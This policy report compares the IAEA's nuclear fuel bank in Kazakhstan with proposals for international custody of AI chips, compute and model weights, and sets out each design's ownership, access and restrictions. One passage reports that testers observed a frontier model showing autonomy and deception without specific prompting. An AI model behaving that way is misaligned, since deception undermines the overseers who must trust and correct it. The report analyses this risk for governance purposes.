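# International Custody of Frontier AI Chips and Model Weights, Compared with Nuclear Fuel Banks

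## What is a nuclear fuel bank, and what would an AI version hold?

A nuclear fuel bank is a reserve of reactor fuel material from which a state can buy if its usual supplier cuts it off. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that promotes civilian nuclear power and inspects states to check that they do not divert it to weapons, has owned such a reserve since 2019. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a plant in eastern Kazakhstan. A country that trusts its fuel supply has one less reason to build its own uranium enrichment plant. This matters to its neighbours because an enrichment plant can make bomb material as well as fuel.

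*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history as a model for governing artificial intelligence (AI). Several compare the advanced chips that AI needs to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, because both are chokepoints, physical inputs that a builder cannot do without. Few companies make those chips, and few own the most capable AI models, so a state that depends on AI could lose access to it, much as a state that imports reactor fuel could lose its supply. An international body might hold chips or models on behalf of such states, or it might hold them to stop anyone from using them.

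### Enrichment and the fuel it makes

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. About 7 atoms in every 1,000 are uranium-235, a lighter form (isotope) of uranium that splits readily enough to run an ordinary reactor. Enrichment is the industrial process that raises the share of uranium-235. Power reactors need a few per cent. *From Theory to Reality*, Harvey's survey of fuel-supply guarantees from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives a range of 2 to 4.95 per cent for the uranium in a separate Russian reserve. Uranium below 20 per cent counts as low-enriched uranium (LEU), and nobody can make a bomb from it without enriching it further. Weapons-grade uranium is roughly 90 per cent uranium-235.

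Reactor fuel is closer to weapons grade than those percentages suggest. Suppose a plant starts with 1,000 uranium atoms, 7 of them uranium-235, and removes only the others. To reach 5 per cent, it must remove 860 atoms, which leaves 7 in 140. Removing another 105 brings the batch to 20 per cent, 23 or so more bring it to 60 per cent, and a final 4 bring it to 90 per cent. Real plants lose some uranium-235 along the way, and effort is not exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed, but most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb is already complete by the time uranium can fuel a power station. This is why Iran's stock at 60 per cent causes alarm. Reuters' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says* describes that stock as a short step from weapons grade.

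A state that has reactor fuel but no enrichment plant therefore poses little danger, because it cannot enrich the fuel further. An enrichment plant would give it that ability since, as Harvey notes, the same facility can produce either power-station fuel or weapons material after fairly small modifications. Other governments must then judge the owner's intentions, which can change faster than anyone can dismantle the plant.

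Most states with nuclear power buy their enriched uranium abroad, and the market generally works. Some still worry that a supplier's government could cut them off for political reasons. That worry can be sincere, but a government can also use it to publicly justify an enrichment plant it wants for other reasons. A credible promise of fuel would ease the worry and make that justification less convincing.

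### The bank in Kazakhstan

Governments have discussed shared control of nuclear fuel since the 1950s. The International Peace Institute's *Nuclear Energy, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament* (2010) dates the revival of interest to 2003 and says that most proposals since then have had the modest aim of guaranteeing that fuel supplies won't be cut off for reasons unrelated to proliferation. By 2008 the IAEA had twelve such proposals to consider.

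The scheme that became the LEU Bank began in September 2006, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-governmental organisation, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett on condition that governments provided another $100 million, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank*. NTI's fact sheet *IAEA LEU Bank* lists the governments' pledges: $49.54 million from the United States, up to about $32 million from the European Union, $10 million each from the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait, and $5 million from Norway. Kuwait's pledge, in March 2009, brought the governments' total past $100 million. The IAEA rounds the overall total to $150 million. Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*, an IAEA account, says this covers construction and the expected running costs until 2036. None of the money comes from the IAEA's regular budget.

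The IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors authorised the bank on 3 December 2010, but filling it took nine more years. Kazakhstan offered to host it in July 2011. The agency then had to reach agreements with Kazakhstan and with the states the uranium would cross, and the storage building opened in August 2017. The French company Orano delivered 32 cylinders on 17 October 2019, and Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's state uranium company, delivered the remaining 28 on 10 December. Jawerth calls the uranium purchase the largest single purchase in the agency's history.

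The bank is small. Its 90 tonnes can fill the empty core of one 1,000-megawatt light-water reactor (the most common type) or refuel a running one three times. The IAEA says that is enough to power a large city for three years. The world had around 440 power reactors in 2021. The bank could keep one reactor running through a long supply interruption, or refuel three reactors once each, but it could do very little for a country with a large fleet under a lasting embargo.

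Other countries have similar arrangements, but the Kazakh reserve differs in that no single country owns or controls it. Russia keeps a reserve of 120 tonnes at Angarsk in Siberia, which the IAEA valued at about $250 million when the two sides signed the agreement in 2010. Russia pays for it, and the IAEA's Director General decides on releases. The United States also has a reserve. Britain devised an arrangement with no stock, called an "enrichment bond", under which a supplier's government promises in advance not to block exports to a customer that the IAEA has cleared.

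### How a state would draw on it

Suppose a country runs one power reactor, and its supplier's government halts shipments of enriched uranium after a diplomatic quarrel. Under the IAEA's rules, the country can draw on the bank only if the disruption comes from exceptional circumstances and it has failed to find low-enriched uranium on the commercial market, from another government or by any other route. A price dispute would not qualify because, according to NTI, the cause must be neither technical nor commercial.

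The country must also meet three safeguards conditions. It must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a treaty under which the IAEA applies its checks to all of a state's peaceful nuclear activities. The agency must have concluded in its most recent Safeguards Implementation Report that the country diverted no declared nuclear material. And the Board must not have any safeguards problem in that country under consideration. There are no further conditions, so the country need not have accepted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

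The Director General, the agency's head, then decides whether the request meets the criteria and keeps the Board informed. Harvey considers this step the core of the guarantee, because states can read the criteria in advance and a neutral official applies them. But a state that the agency has criticised, such as Iran, may not regard the Director General as impartial. Harvey replies that one hostile government cannot block a state with a false accusation, because a majority of the Board could reject it. This protection is weaker for a state with many opponents.

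If the answer is yes, the state signs a supply agreement and pays before anything leaves the store. The payment covers the full cost of restocking, so the donors do not have to give again. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that the state pays the market price at the time of supply. The bank therefore protects buyers from being refused supply, but not from high prices during a worldwide shortage.

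Under the agreement, the buyer may use the LEU only to make fuel for a power reactor. Without the IAEA's consent, it may not enrich the uranium further, reprocess it (separate out the plutonium that forms in used fuel) or transfer it to anyone else. Inspectors track the uranium wherever it goes. Further enrichment is restricted because, as the arithmetic above shows, a state with an enrichment plant could make weapons-grade uranium from LEU with much less work than from natural uranium.

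Once payment arrives, the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, which runs the store, prepares the cylinders and ships them by train. They contain uranium hexafluoride, the form used in enrichment plants, rather than finished fuel. Another factory must convert it, typically into an oxide, and shape it for the particular reactor. The bank keeps no reserve of those services, so a state that had lost both its enricher and its fuel manufacturer would still have no usable fuel. Transport also takes time, and Orano's shipment from France took more than four weeks by truck, ship and train.

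As far as the public record shows, no state has gone through these steps. The plant confirmed in August 2024 that nobody had asked for the reserve since it opened, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* (2024). Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* (2025) reported that an IAEA mission reviewed the store's safety in September 2025 and found the necessary measures in place. In May 2026, The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Offers the IAEA a Practical Option on Iran* (2026) still gave the stock as 90 tonnes. A full store does not strictly rule out a sale, because the buyer pays for the refill, so we can be certain the reserve was unused only up to August 2024.

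The bank's non-use is hard to interpret. The bank would go unused if it were a last resort alongside a working market, but also if it met a need that rarely arises. John Ritch, then head of the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, suspected the latter when the IAEA's Board approved the bank. World Nuclear News quoted his complaint that nobody had described a plausible case in which governments refuse fuel to a country that keeps its commitments, and the country then gets it from those same governments through the IAEA.

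The terms of access are deliberately light. To avoid distorting the commercial market, the bank sells only to states that the market has failed to supply. But a buyer does not have to give up enrichment or promise never to start, even though the bank's backers promoted it as an alternative to national enrichment plants. The bank omits this condition for political reasons. Many developing countries suspected that fuel guarantees were the first step towards taking away their right to enrich. At a 2010 conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 states, rejected in principle any attempt to discourage peaceful nuclear work on the ground that it was "sensitive". Its members held 14 of the Board's 35 seats. The Board and the wider membership therefore stressed that supply guarantees add to existing treaty rights and do not replace them (Arms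 Control Association, 2015).

Harvey also gives an argument for light terms that does not depend on votes. If the bank will serve more states, more states may feel able to rely on the market. Russia's International Uranium Enrichment Center, a company at Angarsk with Kazakh and Ukrainian minority shareholders, is stricter and sells enrichment only to states that have no enrichment capability of their own. It can set this condition because the IAEA has no say in its decisions. How well a fuel guarantee is designed is a separate question from whether any government has ever decided against building an enrichment plant because of one.

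A fuel bank is much more limited than the international control that some governments considered at the start of the nuclear age. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, an American plan of 1946, would have had nations surrender the technology to an international organisation, which would control the raw materials and, in Hatz's summary, hold a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the version that the United States put to the United Nations. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a less sweeping plan, in which governments would give part of their own stocks of uranium and fissile material to an international agency, which would guard the material and allot it to peaceful uses. The proposal led to the IAEA, founded in 1957, though the agency never became the large storehouse Eisenhower had described. The IAEA's LEU Bank takes neither technology nor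 stockpiles from states, and the agency bought its uranium on the open market with donated money.

### Chips, compute and weights

AI differs from nuclear technology in ways that critics of the comparison often list. It is useful across the whole economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private firms lead its development, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can still be useful, because we also learn something by finding out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Judging whether a policy would carry over requires knowing what AI is made of.

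A modern AI model is a fixed pattern of arithmetic with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called its weights. Training sets these numbers, which start out random. A computer feeds a stretch of text into the model, compares the model's prediction of the next word or word fragment (a "token") with the actual next token, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, usually followed by further training on tasks and human feedback. The result is a file of numbers. During inference, a computer loads this file and runs the same arithmetic on a user's request to produce an answer token by token, without changing the weights.

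Both jobs run on AI chips, specialised processors that carry out enormous numbers of multiplications at once. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres, which supply power, cooling and the fast connections that let many chips work on one problem. This computing power is called compute, a word people use both for a stock of chips and for the work the chips do over time.

As a rule of thumb, training a model with *N* weights on *D* tokens of text takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, and inference takes about 2*N* for each token the model handles. Many newer models use only a fraction of their weights on any one token, and for them *N* should count only that fraction. Training a hypothetical model with 500 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, while a 1,000-token answer would take about 10¹⁵. The training run would therefore take as much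 computation as some 60 billion answers, which a service with hundreds of millions of daily users could produce within months. At two bytes per weight, the finished model would take up one terabyte and fit on a portable drive.

In that example, the chips and the buildings around them make up almost all of the physical bulk. The weights, which hold everything the training produced, have no mass and can't be used until somebody loads them onto enough chips.

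A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far, so which models qualify changes as new ones appear. Most frontier developers keep their weights private and sell access over the internet. Customers send requests and get answers back, but never receive the weights. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models.

### What a custodian could hold, and why

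An international body, called the custodian in this report, could hold one of four things, three of which have rough counterparts in the nuclear schemes of the 2000s.

The closest AI equivalent to the LEU Bank would be a store of unused chips. The custodian would buy them, keep them in a warehouse, and ship them to an eligible state that could no longer buy its own. Like the bank's uranium, the chips would not be ready to use on arrival, because the state would first have to provide a building, electricity, networking and software.

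The custodian could instead own a running data centre and give states time on it. The chips would stay in place, and states would receive only the results. A better parallel for this arrangement is an enrichment centre under shared ownership. In 2008 Germany proposed one on territory that a host state would cede to the IAEA. According to Harvey, a company that already had enrichment technology would run the plant, and the partner states would receive its services without learning how the technology worked.

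Weights are the third candidate, and have no good counterpart in the fuel trade. A custodian that sends out a model file still has the file, whereas a bank that ships a tonne of LEU has a tonne less. Weights are closer to the design of a centrifuge (the spinning machine that enriches uranium) than to the enriched uranium it produces.

Finally, a custodian could hold only rights to use a model, under a contract entitling it to a set amount of inference from a company that keeps the weights and chips. Britain's enrichment bond worked on this principle. The IAEA would certify that a customer qualified, and a government would be bound to let its suppliers deliver. Such a guarantee costs little, but it is only as reliable as the supplier's promise. Harvey concedes that no court could punish a supplier state that broke the bond, and that the state would suffer only the embarrassment of having refused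 a customer the IAEA had cleared.

The custodian's purpose matters as much as its holdings. Under a supply guarantee, the purpose of the LEU Bank, the custodian promises eligible states access if their ordinary suppliers fail. Withholding has the opposite aim of keeping chips or weights out of use or away from certain actors. Exclusive development, which follows the logic of the 1946 plan, goes furthest. Only the custodian may train frontier models, and everyone else uses what it makes.

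An institution set up to guarantee supply is poorly prepared to withhold material, as a recent case in Kazakhstan shows. The country already hosts the LEU Bank, which guarantees fuel supply. In May 2026 the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said that Kazakhstan was also willing to take Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium if Washington and Tehran reached a deal, according to Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran's uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026). But the LEU Bank could not simply accept the Iranian uranium. The Times of Central Asia pointed out that the bank's mandate covers only low-enriched uranium for peaceful reactor fuel, so holding it would require new legal documents, funding and custody rules, and probably a separate building.

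Four objects and three purposes give twelve combinations:

| The custodian holds | Supply guarantee | Withholding | Exclusive development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle chips | Ships chips to a state that has lost its supplier | Locks chips away so that nobody can train on them | Takes chips off the market so that no rival can build at scale |
| A running data centre | Gives computing time to states that have been cut off | Refuses certain users or certain kinds of work | Trains frontier models there, while nobody trains them elsewhere |
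| Weights | Releases a copy of a model to an eligible state | Keeps a dangerous model under lock | Keeps the only copies of the models it has trained |
| Rights to use a model | Calls on a company to serve a state that has been cut off | Suspends access for some users or uses | Offers every state the use of its models in place of their own |

Some of these look weak. Idle chips in a warehouse can't develop anything, so in the last column they could only support a data centre somewhere else. Others could exist side by side, and several proposals for AI combine them. Combining them is difficult because a supply guarantee is worth more the closer release is to automatic, while withholding depends on the power to refuse. If the custodian refused a state's neighbour on safety grounds, that state would have reason to doubt its own claim.

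The IAEA largely escapes this conflict because LEU is valuable to a power station but useless for a bomb unless the buyer also has an enrichment plant. The agency can therefore sell it to almost any state in good standing. AI does not obviously offer anything with the same property. Chips, which scholars liken to fissile material, are in one respect closer to an enrichment plant because they can be reused. The chips that answer a hospital's questions today could, in sufficient numbers, train a frontier model next year. Handing over weights gives the recipient the model's whole capability. Computing time and usage rights are closer to LEU, since the custodian can provide answers while it or its supplier keeps the system that produces them. However, somebody then has to decide, request by request, which answers to give, which the IAEA does not have to do when it supplies uranium.

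## Who has proposed international custody of AI, and what would each body hold?

Researchers and think tanks, rather than governments, have written the detailed proposals for putting frontier AI under international control. The main ones date from 2023 or later, and in most of them the new body would train models as well as hold them. They differ most on whether anyone else could still build a frontier model. This matters because what a state wants from a custodian will depend on whether it may build its own AI.

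### A supplier for states that have none

The simplest of these bodies is the Frontier AI Collaborative, which Ho and colleagues (2023) suggested in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* as a way to reach societies that cannot afford to develop advanced AI. It would buy or develop AI systems and distribute them. Member states and international development programmes would fund it, frontier companies would supply suitable technology, and local firms, charities and governments would help identify what people need. More speculatively, Ho and colleagues thought an ambitious enough Collaborative could give states a legitimate route to powerful AI and so make the competition between them less dangerous.

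A literature review from the Institute for Law & AI classes the Collaborative with the nuclear fuel bank, as bodies that distribute the benefits of a technology, and gives the fuel bank as an example of one that attaches conditions. The two are alike mostly in purpose. The LEU Bank sells to paying customers who have lost a supplier, whereas the Collaborative would mainly serve countries that never had one. Since the Collaborative could either acquire systems or develop them, it might end up holding service contracts, weights or a whole data centre, which carry very different risks. Ho and colleagues recognised part of the problem, warning that a body that distributes frontier AI could spread dangerous capabilities and still fail to help the people it exists to serve. The review also criticises most proposals for being vague about the features an institution would need, which seems fair here.

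### Belfield's allied partnership

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a much fuller design. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, describes four institutions that could work together: national rules for frontier AI, an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA, an agreement to sell advanced chips only to states whose rules that agency has certified, and a joint project to train frontier models, which he calls a US-led allied public-private partnership. The joint project is the closest thing in the literature to a fuel bank for AI, and Belfield draws the nuclear comparison himself.

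The partnership's members would be the United States and democratic allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, together with chip and AI companies. They would first need chips. By the time several governments had agreed on a plan, other customers would already have ordered the current generation, so the partnership would promise to buy the next one. Economists call this pledge to buy a product before it exists an advance market commitment, and it gives the manufacturer a reason to make the product. The partnership would then build a data centre, most likely in the United States, where American security agencies would guard it, and train a frontier model there. The US government would make the main decisions after consulting the other members.

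Belfield proposes two ways for members to use the finished model. In the first, the weights stay where they are, and users in member countries reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send it requests. In the second, the partnership securely transfers the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country. The licensee could fine-tune the model, which means training it further for local uses, and serve its own users. Central access lowers the risk of theft and misuse, but local copies respond faster, and Belfield expects members to want the weights anyway.

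The project's members would decide every one or two years whether to buy the next chips and train the next model. Belfield compares this with CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, whose members approved each larger accelerator separately. If the early rounds went well, the remaining private and national projects would merge into the partnership. Rather than ban private developers from training frontier models, Belfield would have chipmakers sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to it, for a set period. Companies outside the partnership could still train smaller models or build products on the partnership's model. After each training run, the partnership would sell or transfer its used chips to licensees in member countries and move on to newer ones.

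All this assumes that frontier AI keeps getting more expensive. In 2024, Belfield thought a training run of 10²⁹ operations was possible by 2030. The data centre would need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, and would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Few companies or governments could afford that alone. He concedes that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, removed the need for such large data centres.

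The partnership differs from the LEU Bank in who can claim access and when. Only members have a claim, and they have it whether or not an ordinary supplier has failed, whereas the IAEA must sell to any state that meets its published criteria, whatever its alliances. Belfield thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable, and he leaves it to others to study a bargain that would give poorer countries access. In ownership the partnership is more like Russia's enrichment centre at Angarsk, where one country leads and partners with small stakes get the product. Belfield's preferred precedent is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies paid different amounts for different degrees of access, while the United States kept first claim on the aircraft. He notes that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

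### Is a trained model like reactor fuel?

Belfield likens the second form of access to a central enrichment plant that makes LEU and ships it under guard to nuclear power stations. The data centre is the plant, the weights are the fuel and the licensees are the power stations. Just as the IAEA monitors the uranium, the International AI Agency would monitor the licensees to stop them from copying the model or fine-tuning it in ways that give it dangerous capabilities.

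The nuclear comparison works reasonably well for data centres. Like an enrichment plant, a frontier training cluster is hard to hide and too expensive for most states, and partners can receive its product without learning to make it.

The comparison with fuel banks works badly for model weights. LEU is safe to send to a power station because the station cannot enrich it. A recipient that wanted a bomb would need an enrichment plant to finish the enrichment, with about 13 per cent of the total still to do by the earlier count of atoms removed.

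The hypothetical model with 500 billion weights took about 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. By the same rule of thumb, fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens would take a licensee 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10⁸, or 3 × 10²⁰ operations, which is one part in 200,000 of the original run. This figure is only an illustration, because the amount of fine-tuning needed to strip out a safeguard or add a harmful skill depends on the model and the skill. But even a thousand times as much would be half a per cent of the original training. The licensee would also already have most of the equipment, as if every nuclear power station came with a small enrichment plant. The chips that run a model can also train it, though fine-tuning needs more memory.

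A model may be dangerous without any fine-tuning. Belfield's concern about fine-tuning presumes that the model arrives without dangerous capabilities, yet he defines frontier AI partly by the significant risks it may pose to national security. A partnership that trained such a model would be sharing those risks along with the benefits. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's *Access is Not Safety* gives a recent example. Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, can find flaws in critical software, which a defender can repair or an attacker can use to break in. The attacker needs no extra step comparable to the further enrichment that turns power-station fuel into bomb material. The paper also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, after tests in July 2026, said it had never before seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.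 Uranium poses no equivalent risk because it does not act on its own.

The partnership could make the comparison with fuel banks more accurate by limiting what it shipped. It might send out a weaker model, or one trained without data on dangerous subjects, so that a recipient would have to do serious further training to misuse it. Belfield's plan already includes risk assessments and tests before, during and after training, and a model that failed them could stay in the central data centre, with access by API only. But members would then receive less than the frontier models they had joined to get. The IAEA can work within the wide gap between useful and dangerous uranium, but for some AI skills, such as software security, there may be hardly any gap.

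The plan to pass on used chips has a similar weakness. It resembles an enrichment centre selling its old centrifuges to power stations. The harm a model can do depends on its abilities, not on how it ranks against other models, so a model two generations behind might still be good enough to attack a hospital's computers. Giving licensees last year's chips would stop them catching up with a partnership that has this year's, but it might not prevent such attacks.

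Belfield's first option, with central access and no transfer of weights, avoids most of these objections. Members would then receive something closer to electricity than to fuel, and they would have nothing left if the partnership switched it off.

### Joint developers that their members would own

Some European organisations have already lost access to a frontier AI model. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey recount that on 2 June 2026 Anthropic opened Mythos 5 to European organisations, including NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Ten days later the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to cut off every foreign national. It lifted the order on 1 July, and the reason it had given turned out to be overstated. For nearly three weeks, a supplier's government had cut these organisations off for reasons unrelated to their conduct, which is the situation the LEU Bank exists to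 address.

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey favour a joint developer as the remedy, not a reserve. Hatz helped to write the underlying plan, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), which was published seven months before the cut-off. The *Blueprint* is addressed to "bridge powers", countries with good researchers, data and some computing power but too little of each to sustain frontier AI alone. By its figures, the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. The bridge powers would pool their resources in a partnership with a few core facilities, fewer than there are member states. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff, and would get guaranteed, cheap access to the resulting models.

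Abecassis and colleagues let the founders decide whether the partnership licenses its models to members, runs them centrally or releases them openly, but assume licensing for illustration. Neither outsiders nor the members' own AI companies would have to stop building AI, and those companies could adapt the shared models and build products on them. This makes the plan the purest supply scheme of the larger proposals. It isn't meant to withhold anything, apart from whatever limits the members put on their own models, and members are guaranteed supply because they own the supplier. A fuel bank protects a state that continues to depend on others, whereas this plan aims to end that dependence for the group, though not necessarily for each country in it.

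The partnership would still depend on chips sold by American companies, and Abecassis and colleagues say the plan assumes continued access to them. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey add that Europe has roughly a tenth of the operational AI compute of the United States and is likely to remain far behind through 2030. They put some hope in distributed training, in which data centres in different countries work on the same training run. Belfield considered something similar but preferred a single location for reasons of cost, efficiency and security. Distributed training would let the members combine their chips but would not give them more, and nobody has yet shown that the newest techniques work at the scale of the largest runs.

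Money is the other difficulty. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading compute cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025, and that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion, though they warn that their method is shaky. They argue that the partnership could strengthen its members even if it never took the lead, by attracting researchers, building up local industry and giving members more weight in negotiations. That may well be right, but guaranteed access to a model well behind the frontier would be worth less to a cybersecurity agency that had just lost access to Mythos.

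A jointly owned supplier has a precedent outside the nuclear field. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and manage a global system of communications satellites. Members put in capital, earned a return on it and paid for what they used. Private companies built the satellites under contract. Each member could own and operate earth stations, the ground equipment that sends and receives signals. The system covered every continent by 1969, in time for the broadcast of the Moon landing.

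Belfield's licensees would play roughly the same role as those earth stations, with a shared system at the centre and national equipment at the edge. But a licensee with a copy of the weights needs nothing more from the centre, whereas an earth station is useless without the satellite and cannot be turned into one. Intelsat is therefore a better precedent for giving members access to a central model than for distributing copies. Its history also suggests that members' interests may change over time. The founders renegotiated the terms within a decade, reducing American control. Intelsat began to face competition from domestic systems in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s, and its members privatised it in 2001.

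In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the research organisation Forethought tentatively favours governments jointly developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. In 2025 it had not claimed that governments ought to develop AI jointly. The proposed project, "Intelsat for AGI", would have nine founding members: the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, whose companies chipmaking depends on. Other countries, including China, could buy in later.

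The organisation would hire AI companies to develop the models and would own them. Half of its data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. If technically feasible, the organisation would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. This comes closest of all the proposals to literal custody, since no single government could unlock the weights. The aim is to stop one member, chiefly the United States, from seizing the project once it succeeds.

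Members would need the organisation's approval to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations. A non-member that also refrained from training such models, and did not attack or hack the members, would be in good standing. It could buy API access to models that the organisation had opened for general use, and would receive a share of the profits. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade, which is far more than access to a reserve. The exchange of restraint for access is central to the scheme, whereas the LEU Bank sets no such condition.

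Forethought's note includes a draft treaty in plain English, which most proposals of this size lack. The note is a work in progress, but its author does not plan to pursue it and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes shared ownership without a custodian. Companies would continue to develop AI, and investors around the world could buy their shares. Foreign shareholders would gain from the companies' success, but dividends would not restore a government's access to a model if the company's home state ordered it to stop service.

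### A single permitted developer

The idea of giving one international body a monopoly on frontier AI is older than most of these plans. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single secure facility, isolated from the internet, as the only place where anyone could develop advanced AI. The signatory states would ban training runs above a set amount of compute everywhere else. Cloud-computing providers would block such runs, and governments would track AI chips and refuse to export them to states that stayed out or broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue as before.

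MAGIC would share its results more readily than its models. Hausenloy and colleagues expected the first outputs to be scientific advances, such as new medical treatments, which cost almost nothing to share with one more country. If the consortium later built general systems that it judged safe, members would share in the economic gains. Most members would never see the research itself, for security reasons. They would therefore be promised a share of whatever the consortium chose to make, but would have no claim to a particular service.

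Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly set aside political feasibility and the laws that a ban would need. The proposal also seems dated now. The consortium was to begin by experimenting with the largest models of 2023, those at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4, and make them safer before moving beyond that level, but developers have long since moved beyond it without the consortium.

A 2026 plan for an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would create a similar monopoly by controlling hardware. The organisation would gather most frontier computing power into a few secure sites, starting with existing large data centres, and would coordinate the development of safe AI there. Nobody could do AI research above a compute threshold anywhere else, and the threshold would fall as better algorithms made each chip more productive. Member states would use the organisation's models for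 approved purposes, on chips that it tracked. Quotas would divide the computing power based on population and need, not just existing wealth. As conditions settled, states would regain control of more of the chips and the organisation would turn mainly to monitoring.

The plan's quotas would give every member a claim before any crisis begins. But the same organisation would punish violations, first by restricting a state's access to the best models and, in grave cases, by reducing its access to computing power in general. A government that expected to quarrel with the organisation could not rely on its quota. The plan is still an outline, with a longer version in draft.

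### Monitored chips that stay with their owners

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that no one, including an international body, should build the next generation of AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) as a likely cause of human extinction. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

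The treaty measures computing capacity in units of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a facility that its government had declared to the coalition's technical body. States would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them where necessary and submit a register of every chip. They would then update the register at least every 90 days. Before moving chips, they would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

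The limit of 16 follows from the treaty's limits on training. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could reach the lower threshold easily but the upper one only slowly.

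The treaty leaves the chips with their owners. Scher and colleagues state in their commentary that consolidation "does not require that governments take ownership of chips". A large data centre would stay where it is, in private hands, with inspectors and monitoring equipment inside. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers do. Scher and colleagues mention that the US government could seize chips, with compensation, under its power to take private property for public use, but the treaty does not depend on this.

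The treaty therefore separates custody from ownership, as the IAEA does in most of its work. The agency owns the LEU Bank's uranium, but it inspects far more nuclear material that belongs to others. Under the treaty, owners could keep running existing AI services but would have to switch off any group of chips whose activity inspectors could not verify. Chip sales to member states would carry a presumption of approval, and sales to other states a presumption of denial. This access would be an incentive to join, but the coalition would keep no stock to replace what a member had lost.

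Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and had published the weights of many of them. They acknowledge that the treaty could limit further training of those models but could not stop people from using them. A monopoly like MAGIC's would now face the same problem.

Their proposal is the most complete legal text of the group, with numbered articles, arms control precedents and a staged path to the full agreement. They describe its numbers as best guesses and accept that the political will to adopt it does not exist.

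### How the proposals compare

No government appears to have proposed a true fuel bank for AI, which would hold chips, computing time, weights or usage rights that no single state controlled. It would release them to any state that met published criteria and had lost its ordinary supplier, without asking the state to give up building its own. None of the researchers' designs meets all of these conditions either. The Collaborative comes closest in purpose, and Belfield's partnership in how it would work. The three bodies with the strongest control over AI would all restrict what others may build.

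| Proposed body | What it would hold | Who would own it | Who could use it | Could others still build frontier models? | How far the design goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Collaborative (2023) | AI systems that it buys or develops | Left open | Mainly societies without their own frontier AI | Yes | Sketch |
| MAGIC (2023) | One secure facility and the models trained there | The consortium | Signatories, who share results and later profits | No, above a compute cap | Outline without legal rules |
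| Allied public-private partnership (2024) | The newest chips, a US data centre and the weights | Allied governments and companies, under US leadership | Users or licensees in member countries | Yes, but perhaps without the newest chips | Five phases, no treaty text |
| Bridge-power partnership (2025) | Pooled data centres and jointly developed models | The members, on terms the founders would set | Members, probably under licence | Yes | Policy memo with cost projections |
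| Draft superintelligence agreement (2025) | Nothing of its own; it monitors clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Existing owners keep their chips | Those owners, for permitted work | No, above 10²⁴ operations | Full draft text and staged path |
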